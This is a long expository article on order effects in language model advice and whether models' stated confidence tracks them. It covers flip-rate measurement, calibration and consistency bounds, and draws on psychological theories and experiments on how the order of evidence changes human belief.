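# Order effects in language model advice and whether stated confidence tracks them

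## What order effects are and what it means for confidence to track them

An order effect is a change in an answer or judgment caused only by the order in which the same material appears. Both people and large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show order effects. These effects matter especially for advice, because people asking for it usually list the choices or facts in whatever order they come to mind, and then see only one reply.

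Suppose a parent names two paint colours and asks which is best for a child's room. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, put this question to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, using pairs of similarly suitable colours in both orders. They set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero. Each model chose the same position in the list at least 98% of the time, so a parent who listed green before blue instead of blue before green would nearly always get a different recommendation. Those models date from 2024, but Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, audited 18 models in May 2026 and found none whose answers were independent of order.

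### Options, evidence and questions

The paint example concerns option order, the order of the choices. Evidence order is the order of the facts or documents that the model receives before it answers. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) studied evidence order with six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence, and the model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading the two parts in one order or the other. They distinguish this from option order because a preference for a position in a list affects which reply the model chooses, while evidence order affects how information combines over time. Question order is the order in which questions are asked. In a survey they describe, people's answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore shifted with the order of the two questions.

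Experiments on option order have to separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to pick any one of four meaningless identifiers, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied their order. A Cohere Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 picked the first identifier in all 50 replies. Both preferences are arbitrary, but only Grok 3 shows a position bias, a systematic preference for whichever option is in a given position, so only its choice changes when the list is reordered.

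### When order should not matter

For evidence, the standard comes from Bayes' rule, which prescribes how a probability should change when new information arrives. The rule is simplest in odds. Start with the odds that a hypothesis is true, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence: how probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

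log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio of evidence 1 + log ratio of evidence 2

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a used car's gearbox is failing, and the odds start even. A mechanic's report is ten times as likely if the gearbox is failing, and a smooth test drive is four times as likely if the gearbox is sound. Decibans express odds as ten times their base-10 logarithm, so even odds are 0, the report adds 10 and the drive subtracts about 6. The total is about 4 decibans, which is odds of 2.5 to 1 or a probability of about 71%. Reading about the drive first gives the same total, 0 − 6 + 10.

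The argument still holds when pieces of evidence overlap. If the mechanic also took the test drive, the second ratio has to allow for what the first piece already revealed, so the amount each piece contributes may depend on the order. The total is the same in either order because it always equals the ratio for both pieces together.

Two people who see the same evidence in different orders may reasonably hold different views partway through, but they should agree once they have seen all of it. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gives the same observations in different orders to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function. The order affected when the Gaussian process's uncertainty shrank, but not its final state. The language model's final state could vary with the order.

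Nothing in the design of a language model ensures that it gives the same answer when the same evidence is reordered. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when their order carries no information, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) explains that predictions from such data should stay the same under any reordering. But a transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes each item in a sequence along with its position, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out, so the order is part of its input even when it carries no information. Training can make models less sensitive to order. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models fine-tuned on a Bayesian assistant's behaviour performed similarly on original and shuffled evidence.

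The standard is simpler for options. Choosing the best one requires comparing them, and an option's position in the list doesn't affect how good it is.

Sometimes, though, the order is information. A user who lists three flats from favourite to least favourite has given the adviser a ranking, and shuffling the list destroys it. A question about "the second image" changes meaning when the images are reordered. Paruchuri and colleagues removed such questions from their tests of image order, including 52 of the 70 questions in one set.

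Chronology is the hardest case, since people often narrate events in the order they happened and leave out the dates. An experimenter can add dates to the text, which makes the order redundant, and then vary the order and the dates separately. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) does this with time-stamped readings, placing the more recent source sometimes first and sometimes last. Order may still affect a model's response when dates are given. In *Effects of Temporal Information Structure on Causal Explanations*, a study of how models explain lung cancer trends, explanations based on accurate temporal information were more specific to the disease when events came in random order than in chronological order.

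### Counting flips

A flip occurs when reordering changes the content of an answer. If a model answers "B" both before and after the two options trade places, it has flipped, because "B" now refers to the other option. For free text, the experimenter has to decide when two replies mean the same thing. Paruchuri and colleagues used another language model to decide this, which lowered the apparent rate of change by 10 to 90 percentage points compared with counting every difference in wording.

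The flip rate is the share of items on which a flip happens, and it needs to be reported with the number of orders tested. Paruchuri and colleagues ask each question in six orders and count a flip if the six answers are not all the same. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) uses two orders, the original and one shuffle. The number of orders makes a large difference because each added order is another chance for the answers to disagree, and any disagreement already found still counts.

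Suppose that on every question each order independently has a 90% chance of producing the usual answer and a 10% chance of producing one particular other answer. Two orders agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the flip rate is 18%. With three orders it is 27%, and with six it is 47%. The model is equally unstable in all three cases, so a flip rate over six orders can't be compared directly with one over two.

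Some common statistics can miss flips. Satla and Nagaraj asked GPT-4o 50 questions with known answers, then asked them again with new option labels. It got 39 right both times, but 11 answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right and one from one wrong answer to another. Averages over balanced orders can also mislead. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, notes that an agent that always picks the first-listed product will choose each of two products half the time, just as an indifferent agent would.

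Flip rates miss shifts in belief that don't change the verdict, such as when reordering moves a model's probability of guilt from 60% to 75%. For graded judgments, the size of the shift is the better measure. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures it in decibans, by placing one piece of evidence at four positions among neutral filler and subtracting the average belief at the three later positions from the belief at the first.

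### Subtracting chance

A model may also change its answer when the order stays the same, because replies usually involve some randomness and commercial systems are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero. The same-order control measures how often this happens by running one fixed order several times. Subtracting that rate from the flip rate under reordering gives the part due to order.

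Paruchuri and colleagues report results for Gemini-Pro 3.1 on a set of hard medical questions. Out of every 100 questions, about 20 received more than one answer when the model saw the evidence in six different orders. When it saw the same order six times, about 11 did. The excess is 9 questions in 100, less than half of the raw 20. Both conditions need the same number of calls because each extra call adds another chance for random disagreement, so comparing six orders with two repeats would inflate the excess.

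The subtraction works only for totals. It cannot identify which 9 of the 20 questions flipped because of order, and it can give a negative number when the test is noisy. Satla and Nagaraj use a smaller version, with one reordering and one exact repeat per question. This takes few enough runs to be practical for 41 models, but a single repeat cannot show whether order caused any individual change.

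### Stated confidence, computed confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its reply, in words or as a number. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 immediately after each recommendation. Computed confidence is a score calculated from the model's internal workings or behaviour. It may come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a small classifier applied to the network's internal activations.

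Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average of |p(correct | c) − c|, where c is the confidence. In practice, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If 70 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the gap is 20 points.

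A confidence score can be well calibrated even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty and a confidence score that depended only on the difficulty. Its calibration error was 0.01, close to perfect. They were studying repeated answers and rewordings, not reordering, but the same problem would apply. If changing the order changed the answer to a question, this kind of score would be the same for both answers.

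### Three meanings of "tracks"

The claim that confidence tracks order effects can mean three different things, and a model may satisfy one while failing the others.

Confidence can track order effects *across questions*, meaning that a model states lower confidence on questions where reordering the list changes its answer than on questions where it doesn't. Only the ranking matters here, so a model that states 99% on stable questions and 95% on unstable ones passes, even though 95% is far too high for an answer that depends on the order of a list.

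Stated confidence may track order effects *in level*, meaning that on questions where the answer flips when the order changes, confidence is no higher than the instability justifies. A model that states 50% on every question does well by this measure, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish stable answers from unstable ones.

Confidence may also track order effects *within a question*, by changing between the two orders. Suppose a model recommends blue at 90% in one order and green at 90% in the other. The stated confidence is the same, but if these are the only two options, the implied probability that blue is better has fallen from 90% to 10%, a swing of 19 decibans. If the model had instead recommended blue at 52% and green at 51%, the swing would have been about half a deciban, a small change around even odds. Because the stated number alone can mislead, a proper comparison uses the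 probability of the same answer in both orders.

Stated confidence can warn someone who sees a single reply only if it tracks order effects across questions or in level. Tracking within a question doesn't help them, because seeing it requires running both orders, which already shows whether the advice flips.

Tracking in level is also the easiest kind to measure badly. Paruchuri and colleagues subtract a model's stated doubt (100% minus its confidence) from its flip rate, and treat the remainder as risk not reflected in the stated confidence. All seven models they tested had a positive remainder. But testing more orders raises the flip rate without changing the chance that a single answer is wrong. Suppose the earlier model, which gives its usual answer in 90% of orders, is always right when it gives that answer and wrong otherwise. If it always states 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated,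 yet over six orders it flips on 47% of questions, leaving a remainder of 37 points. A fair test of level has to compare confidence with accuracy, which normally requires an answer key.

### A bound that needs no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using contradictions to find mistakes where nobody can verify the answers, because decisions that break a logical rule cannot all be right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives a simple case. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72, and also agrees that 61 is greater than 72, has made at least one error, and an examiner can establish this without comparing the numbers.

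Suppose a question has exactly one right answer and the model gives different answers when the order changes. At most one of them is right, so accuracy over the pair is at most 50%. The same limit applies to any collection of such pairs. If the model's average confidence on the collection is 90%, it is at least 40 percentage points too high, whatever the right answers are.

When a question is asked in several orders, its average accuracy across them cannot exceed the share of orders that give the most common answer. If five of six orders give one answer and the sixth gives another, the limit is 83%. If three orders give three different answers, the limit is a third. Paruchuri and colleagues show an example in which a question about an actress's film role received three different answers when the same evidence was presented in three orders. Across a whole test, if a share *f* of the questions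 get different answers in two orders, average accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − *f*/2.

Satla and Nagaraj's GPT-4o results can be used to check this. They changed the labels rather than the order, but the same arithmetic applies. GPT-4o's answers changed on 11 of 50 questions, which caps its average accuracy across the two labelings at 89%. Its actual accuracy was 78%. On the 11 changed questions, 10 of its 22 answers (45%) were right.

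A model can have the 40-point excess and still be well calibrated overall. The imaginary model that is right in 90% of orders, and always states 90%, flips on 18% of questions between two orders. It is right half the time on those questions and almost 99% of the time on the rest, which averages out to 90%. But it states 90% for both groups, so its confidence fails to track the difference between them.

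The bound also works in only one direction. Consistent answers don't prove accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake in every order. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which studies repeated answers to one prompt, found that on 6.6% of problems the model gave the right answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often. The bound applies whatever caused the contradiction. Two answers to the same order that differ by chance limit accuracy in the same way, so the same-order control is still needed to attribute a contradiction to the order.

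The bound's first premise, that there is one right answer, is false for much advice. For example, two colours may both suit the room. If the model's stated confidence is that a colour is a good choice, it can recommend each in turn at 90% and be right both times. Vardi and Sedoc argue that a reversal between closely matched options need not be a defect, since it may show that there was no strong reason to prefer either.

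A reversal can matter even when the options are closely matched. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026), the published version of the paint study, distinguishes breaking a tie from overturning a preference. The 2025 version illustrates the difference with invented values. Suppose one option is worth 5 to the model and the other 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. The first-listed option then always wins, so half the time the model recommends the option it values less. To tell the two situations apart, the researchers raise the model's temperature and ask many times in both orders. If one option wins clearly more than half the time overall, the model had a preference and the order was overriding it.

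Stated confidence can reach 100% even when advice is this inconsistent. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. GPT-5.4-mini reported 100% confidence in its recommendation, but it did not give the same recommendation consistently, either when the identical question was repeated or in a set of tests that mixed swapped options with rewordings. Neither venue is provably the right answer, so the 50% bound cannot be used to measure how much too high the confidence was. Researchers can still test whether confidence in such advice is lower on questions where recommendations reverse, and whether it changes when they do.

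## A psychological theory of how order changes belief

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, is one of the best-known psychological theories of how the order of evidence affects people's beliefs. It describes a person who keeps one current opinion and moves it up or down as evidence arrives. It predicts when the first items will have more influence (primacy) and when the last ones will (recency). The theory deals with evidence about a single question, such as whether a defendant is guilty, so it doesn't explain why someone would favour whichever colour comes first in a list.

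### The update rule

The theory gives the belief after each item of evidence as

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

S_(k−1) is the belief before item k and S_k is the belief after it, both between 0 and 1. The item is x_k, and s(x_k) is its strength as the person judges it. R is the reference point with which the person compares that strength. The weight w_k, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between s(x_k) and R is added to the belief.

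When people judge whether a claim is true, they treat each piece of evidence as counting for or against it. Hogarth and Einhorn call this evaluation. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) represents evaluation with evidence strengths from −1 to +1 and a reference point of 0, so evidence for the claim raises belief and evidence against it lowers belief.

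The weight depends on what the person already believes. For negative evidence it is αS_(k−1), the current belief times the person's sensitivity to negative evidence. For positive evidence it is β(1 − S_(k−1)), the remaining distance to certainty times the person's sensitivity to positive evidence. Under this contrast rule, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, the same disconfirming item has more impact on a stronger belief. If α is 1, an alibi of strength −0.5 lowers belief in guilt by 45 points for someone who is 90% sure, but by only 10 points for someone who is 20% sure.

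### Two items in two orders

Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether a builder is honest and starts with a belief of 0.5. A former client's reference has strength +0.5 and another client's complaint has strength −0.5. Both sensitivities are 1.

If the reference comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it adds 0.25 and belief rises to 0.75. The complaint then has a weight of 0.75, so it subtracts 0.375. If the complaint comes first, its weight is 0.5 and belief falls to 0.25. The reference then has a weight of 0.75 and adds 0.375.

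| Order | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, then complaint | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Complaint, then reference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

A Bayesian who treated the two items as equally strong evidence in opposite directions would end at 0.5 in both orders. Under the contrast rule, the second step is 1.5 times as large as the first, so belief ends up past its starting point.

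The order of the evidence therefore reverses the conclusion. The homeowner thinks the builder is probably dishonest when the reference comes first and probably honest when the complaint comes first, with 62.5% confidence in each case. As with the blue and green recommendations at 90%, equal confidence in opposite conclusions doesn't show that belief stayed the same, because the probability of honesty differs by 25 percentage points, or about 4.4 decibans.

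A little algebra shows how general this is. Call the strength of the positive item *a* and that of the negative item −*b*, keep both sensitivities at 1, and let S_0 be the starting belief. The two end points are

positive first: S_0(1 − a)(1 − b) + a(1 − b)

negative first: S_0(1 − a)(1 − b) + a

The second is larger by *ab*, whatever the starting belief. With other sensitivities, the gap is αβ*ab*. So the theory predicts a recency effect for any pair of conflicting items, and a larger effect when the items are stronger. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported this pattern in people, with larger recency effects when the conflicting items were farther apart in subjective value.

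The starting belief affects whether the two confidence figures match. A homeowner who starts at 0.8 ends at 0.45 or 0.70, depending on the order, so the conclusion still reverses, but confidence is 55% in one order and 70% in the other. The figures match exactly in the first example because it starts at even odds and uses items of equal strength.

In that symmetrical case, the theory implies that confidence rises with the size of the order effect. Belief ends at 0.5 − *a*²/2 or 0.5 + *a*²/2, depending on the order. Two items of strength 0.2 leave it at 48% or 52%, while two of strength 0.9 leave it at 9.5% or 90.5%. The Bayesian answer is 50% in every case. If someone reasoned this way, treating their low confidence as a warning of order effects would pick out the questions where order mattered least.

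The result changes if the questions also include some where all the evidence agrees. Each positive item closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, so two positive items of strength 0.5 take belief from 0.5 to 0.875 in either order. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) list both predictions, strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. On a test that mixed the two kinds of question, the homeowner's 62.5% confidence would be lower than the 87.5% on questions with consistent evidence, so confidence would help identify the answers that change with order. Whether confidence tracks order effects across questions can therefore depend on which questions a researcher includes.

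The prediction for consistent evidence also assumes a reference point of zero. Barnett and colleagues describe a variant, from McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in which people require a minimum strength before they count an item as support. If that minimum is 0.2, a witness of strength +0.1 counts as slightly negative and lowers belief in guilt. The minimum can depend on earlier evidence, so a weak prosecution witness might help the case by testifying first but hurt it by testifying after a strong one.

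Barnett and colleagues offer a different explanation for why weak support can backfire. A listener who expects a prosecutor to present the best available evidence can reasonably infer from a weak witness that there is no stronger one. This is one reason to be careful about calling every departure from the simple Bayesian calculation a bias.

### Estimation and weighted averaging

People use a different procedure, which Hogarth and Einhorn call estimation, when they are trying to find a quantity, such as how good a hotel is on a scale of 0 to 100. The evidence is on the same scale as the belief, and the reference point is the current belief itself. Replacing R with S_(k−1) gives

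S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − S_(k−1)]

The estimate moves part of the way towards each new value. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), a study of how people learn about causes, describes this as storing a single value and adjusting it. It suggests that this strategy becomes more attractive when storing each item separately would take too much memory.

Suppose a guest expects a hotel to score 50, then reads reviews giving it 90 and 30, and moves their estimate halfway toward each score. In that order, the estimate goes from 50 to 70 to 50. If the guest reads the lower score first, it goes from 50 to 40 to 65. The last review counts for half of the final estimate, and the first review and the starting value count for a quarter each.

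Estimation does not have to produce recency. If the guest moves the estimate halfway to the first review but only a third of the way to the second, it ends at 56.7 in both orders, which is the plain average of 50, 90 and 30. For order not to matter, each new item has to move the estimate by a smaller fraction, because the estimate already contains more information. Recency results when the fraction falls too slowly, and primacy when it falls too fast.

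Norman Anderson's information integration theory starts from the weights instead. Its averaging rule gives the final judgment as

(w_0s_0 + w_1s_1 + … + w_ns_n) / (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_n)

where s_0 is the initial opinion, s_1 to s_n are the values of the items, and each *w* is the weight of the corresponding value. Order matters only if the weight depends on an item's place in the sequence. Suppose the initial opinion has weight 1, the first review 3 and the second 2. The hotel scores 63.3 if the 90 comes first and 53.3 if the 30 does, which is a primacy effect of 10 points.

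*Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000) describes a version of this theory in which the weights fall because people attend less to each successive item. Wang, Zhang and Johnson object that this version does not specify what controls the loss of attention. A researcher can therefore fit almost any result by choosing the weights after seeing it.

The two theories differ on consistent evidence. In evaluation mode, a strong and a weak item that both support a claim lead to the same belief in either order. Averaging with unequal weights produces a higher final judgment when the stronger item is in the more heavily weighted position. Averaging also means that mildly favourable evidence can lower an opinion, as when a review of 70 pulls down an estimate of 85. In evaluation mode with a zero reference point, any favourable evidence raises belief.

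### One judgment or several

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions also depend on when people give their judgments. In step-by-step responding, people give a judgment after each item, while in end-of-sequence responding they give only one, after seeing all the items.

A person who responds step by step has to update after each item, so the contrast rule applies at every step and conflicting evidence produces recency. Someone who answers only at the end can take the first item as an anchor and combine all the rest into one adjustment. For example, if a guest takes the first of three hotel reviews as the anchor and moves halfway to the average of the other two, the result shows primacy, because the first review counts for half of it and each of the others for a quarter.

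Hogarth and Einhorn expect this to change when the task is complex, meaning that it is unfamiliar or that each item contains a lot of information. Combining many such items at once puts a heavy load on memory. As Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, people then save effort by updating one item at a time, even if nobody has asked for intermediate judgments, and recency returns. In a long series, fatigue makes people less sensitive to later items, which pushes every condition towards primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn count about a dozen items or fewer as short and 17 or more as long. Their predictions for conflicting evidence are:

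| Task | Series | One judgment at the end | Judgment after each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short | Primacy | Recency |
| Simple | Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |
| Complex | Short | Recency | Recency |
| Complex | Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

The table is hard to test because researchers have to decide whether a task is complex. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) found recency among physicians whether they estimated the probability of a diagnosis once at the end or several times along the way. The paper treats this as evidence against the theory because it interprets the theory as predicting primacy for a single final judgment. But if diagnosis is a complex task, the table predicts recency in both conditions.

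The choice of mental process can be just as uncertain. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky decisions in a balloon-inflation game, says its participants may have used evaluation, estimation, step-by-step processing, end-of-sequence processing or a switch between strategies. With this many settings, the theory makes firm predictions only when the experimenter fixes them in advance. Accounting researchers have used the theory heavily, and a review by Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reports some mixed results.

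Qiao and Lagnado provide a clearer challenge. They class legal judgment as complex, yet they found no order effect when people judged the evidence in whole sets, and a recency effect when people judged it piece by piece. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, in which jurors fit the evidence into a single causal narrative before deciding, may explain why order had no effect on judgments of whole sets. The narrative can be much the same whether the prosecution or the defence goes first.

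### UECHO and the firmness of a belief

Wang and colleagues argue that a theory of order effects needs a separate quantity for how firmly someone holds a belief, which both the belief-adjustment model and weighted averaging lack. They distinguish a coin toss, whose long-run odds are known exactly, from an event whose odds are unknown. A person might give both a probability of 50%, but should be much more willing to revise the second figure. Wang and colleagues call resistance to revision "confidence" and say that it comes mainly from experience.

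This differs from stated confidence in an answer, because someone can believe very firmly that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Their theory, UECHO, is a computer simulation that extends Paul Thagard's ECHO. In ECHO, beliefs and observations are nodes in a network, and links between them represent which ones support or contradict each other. The network adjusts the activation of each node, which represents how acceptable the belief is, until the whole set fits together as well as possible. UECHO adds learning from experience, in three ways:

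- The rate at which activations decay falls, so accepted beliefs fade less quickly.
- Sensitivity to positive and negative evidence, the β and α of the belief-adjustment model, also falls.
- Hypotheses gain support of their own from how acceptable they were in the past.

The second change alone would shrink order effects in the belief-adjustment model, because the gap between the two orders is αβ*ab*. In the homeowner example, halving both sensitivities cuts the gap from 25 percentage points to about 6. Halving them also makes the homeowner respond less to each item, so a small order effect can result from stubbornness as well as good judgment.

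Wang and colleagues tested UECHO on a simulated naval task. The network judged whether an approaching aircraft was friendly, based on whether it was on a commercial route and how it responded to a warning. Before any training, the network's final belief that the aircraft was friendly was 23.3 out of 100 when the positive evidence came first and 76.7 when it came last. As with the homeowner, the order reversed the favoured conclusion but didn't change its strength, because 23.3 for friendly is equivalent to 76.7 for hostile. After 36 training examples with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, the gap between the two orders had fallen from 53.4 points to 8.4, and after 144 examples it was 0.8.

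Wang and colleagues say the simulation matched their human participants remarkably well. It did reproduce the fall in recency, but before training, people's final ratings differed by only 8.9 points between the two orders, a sixth of the gap in the network. The simulation covered only recency, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism could produce primacy.

Later evidence goes against the main prediction. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments with a similar aircraft task in which recency persisted despite experience. UECHO is still useful for stating a possibility that the belief-adjustment model leaves out, which is that order effects might be largest where beliefs are least firm. If so, a good measure of firmness would help identify where large order effects are likely.

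### What carries over to language models

A language model that receives all the evidence in one prompt and gives one answer is like a person who responds at the end of a sequence. A model that receives the evidence over several messages and gives its opinion after each is responding step by step. If the theory applies, step-by-step responses should show recency when the evidence conflicts and no order effect when it is consistent, and the recency should grow with the strength of the conflicting items. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing the model's starting belief, because the predicted difference between orders doesn't depend on it.

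In a conversation, the counterpart of the anchor is an opinion the model has already written. If a model has written that a defendant is 75% likely to be guilty, it processes that sentence along with the next piece of evidence. A model that has received the same evidence over several messages without giving an opinion has no such sentence to start from, so comparing the two would show whether stating a view changes the final answer. A model that writes out a running estimate while reasoning about a single prompt may also update step by step, even though its user sees only one answer.

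The original evidence also stays in the conversation, so a language model can process it again when a new item arrives. This weakens the theory's assumption that, in step-by-step updating, a person carries forward only the current belief. Under that assumption, two people who both reach 0.75 by different routes should react identically to the next item if they judge it the same way. People may not fit the assumption either. Sarnoff, an economist at Princeton, concluded from experimental data that participants process signals in aggregate.

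The reasons behind several cells of the table do not apply to language models. People update step by step in complex tasks because their memory is limited, but a model can draw on every item as long as the text fits in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Forgetting is a doubtful explanation even for people, since Wang and colleagues cite comparisons showing that beliefs are largely independent of which items someone can recall. Fatigue doesn't apply either, because a model runs the same fixed network on the fortieth item as on the first.

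Models could still show primacy or recency for other reasons. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a theoretical paper on people and language models, links primacy to the privileged position of early items in sequential processing, which doesn't require fatigue or a shortage of memory. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found that the same evidence shifted four models' beliefs more when it came first among ten items. This resembles the table's prediction for a short, simple series with one judgment at the end. But the other nine items were neutral, so the contrast rule had no conflicting evidence to act on, and the result supports the prediction but not the mechanism behind it.

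UECHO's learning process has no direct equivalent in an ordinary conversation, because a language model's weights do not change between messages. Researchers can still test its prediction about firmness by comparing topics on which a model has had a lot of relevant training with topics on which it has had little. A model might state 60% confidence because it has good evidence on both sides, or because it has almost no information about the topic. UECHO predicts a larger order effect in the second case, but a user could not tell the two cases apart from the stated 60%.

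## Laboratory experiments on people

Laboratory experiments have found order effects in first impressions, persuasion, auditing and legal judgment, but the results differ on whether the first or the last item has more influence. Only a few experiments also measured confidence.

### First impressions and persuasion

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) described a stranger to two groups using the same six adjectives. A group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and a group of 24 heard the list in reverse. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some faults, while most of the second pictured someone whose difficulties held back their abilities. Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that people interpret the later ones to fit it. For example, participants tended to treat "critical" as a good quality when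 the list began with "intelligent" and as a bad one when it began with "envious".

Another experiment supports this explanation. Asch told a new group that the first three adjectives described one person and the last three described another, then revealed that all six described the same person. In this group, 32 of 52 people had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of the 24 who heard all six words as one description from the start.

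Even in Asch's experiments, order did not affect everyone. When 24 people heard the list in both orders, 14 said their impression changed and 10 said it didn't. Some of the 10 explained that they had waited for the whole list before forming a view.

People might give more weight to the first adjective in a list because speakers usually mention the most important thing first. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested this by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had ordered it at random. Across five experiments with 2,882 participants, Sullivan found a small primacy effect but no evidence that this inference explained it.

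Short lists of adjectives poorly represent the evidence a recruiter or a doctor sees. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) analysed judgments of people's actual behaviour and found that overall impressions were more closely related to judgments of later situations than of earlier ones.

Experiments on persuasion also disagree about whether the first or last argument has more influence. In 1925, Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue, then another arguing the opposite side. Whichever side came first had more influence. Researchers generally accepted this "law of primacy" until 1950, when Cromwell reported that later arguments were more effective. Robert Lana's 1961 experiment suggests that the effect depends on prior knowledge. Participants who heard a long talk about an unfamiliar topic 12 days before hearing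 the arguments for and against favoured the side that came first, while those who heard no talk favoured the side that came last. These results apply more directly to a client listening to two rival advisers than to an adviser weighing evidence.

In memory research, primacy and recency refer instead to better recall of the first and last items in a list. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2018) describes an experiment by Glanzer and Cunitz in which people recalled a list of words either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. After 30 seconds, only the primacy effect remained. If opinions depended on recall in the same way, a short distraction before the final judgment would remove recency. Keeping all the evidence in view, as in Sarnoff's experiment below, separates judgment from recall more directly.

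### Auditors, tax professionals and mock jurors

Auditors collect evidence piece by piece and revise their opinion as they go, so researchers have often used them to test the belief-adjustment model. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and detailed audit scenarios. Order had no significant effect when all the evidence was positive or all of it was negative. With mixed evidence, recency occurred in one experiment only when auditors gave a judgment after each item. In another, it also occurred when they gave a single judgment at the end.

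Tubbs and colleagues conclude that these results support the model, but one result fits it poorly. The model predicts either primacy or recency for a single final judgment, depending on the task's complexity, and the first of the two experiments with mixed evidence found neither.

The finding for consistent evidence did not hold up either. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* had the same people judge evidence in different orders. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in value, even when both supported the same conclusion. Weighted averaging predicts this pattern when the last item has the largest weight. The recency effect also persisted despite training designed to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence.

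Professional experience does not reliably reduce order effects. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency, but Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, found that the effect was no smaller in experienced auditors. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1992), in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, studied judgments about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the information affected experienced tax professionals, but the client's preferred answer did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the opposite pattern.

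These experiments show that trained professionals can still be subject to order effects when they judge material from their own field. They provide weaker evidence about the advice a client finally receives, because auditors and tax advisers can usually go back to the file, ask for more evidence and have a colleague check their work.

How an adviser records opinions may matter as much as experience. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 members of the public four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged guilt after every item ended at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's came last, and their verdicts also depended on the order. Order made no significant difference for people who judged guilt only after each set of four. In a second experiment, participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a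 whole, and order again had no significant effect.

Participants also estimated how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. When they judged item by item, their beliefs changed broadly as Bayes' rule would predict from their own estimates. Bayes' rule produces no order effect when those estimates stay the same, so the order may have changed how strong each item seemed, much as Asch's first adjectives changed the meaning of the later ones. Small errors at each step could also have added up to an order effect. The task took about nine minutes and involved no discussion, so it does not show whether jury deliberation would reduce the effect.

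### What an average can conceal

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave online participants a problem with an exact answer. A spinning wheel selected one of two decks of ten cards, and participants had to work out which. In one version, deck A had six blue cards and four orange, and deck B had the reverse. Participants saw four draws, each from the full deck, and after each draw they stated the probability that each deck had been selected. Drawn cards stayed on the screen, so forgetting could not explain an order effect.

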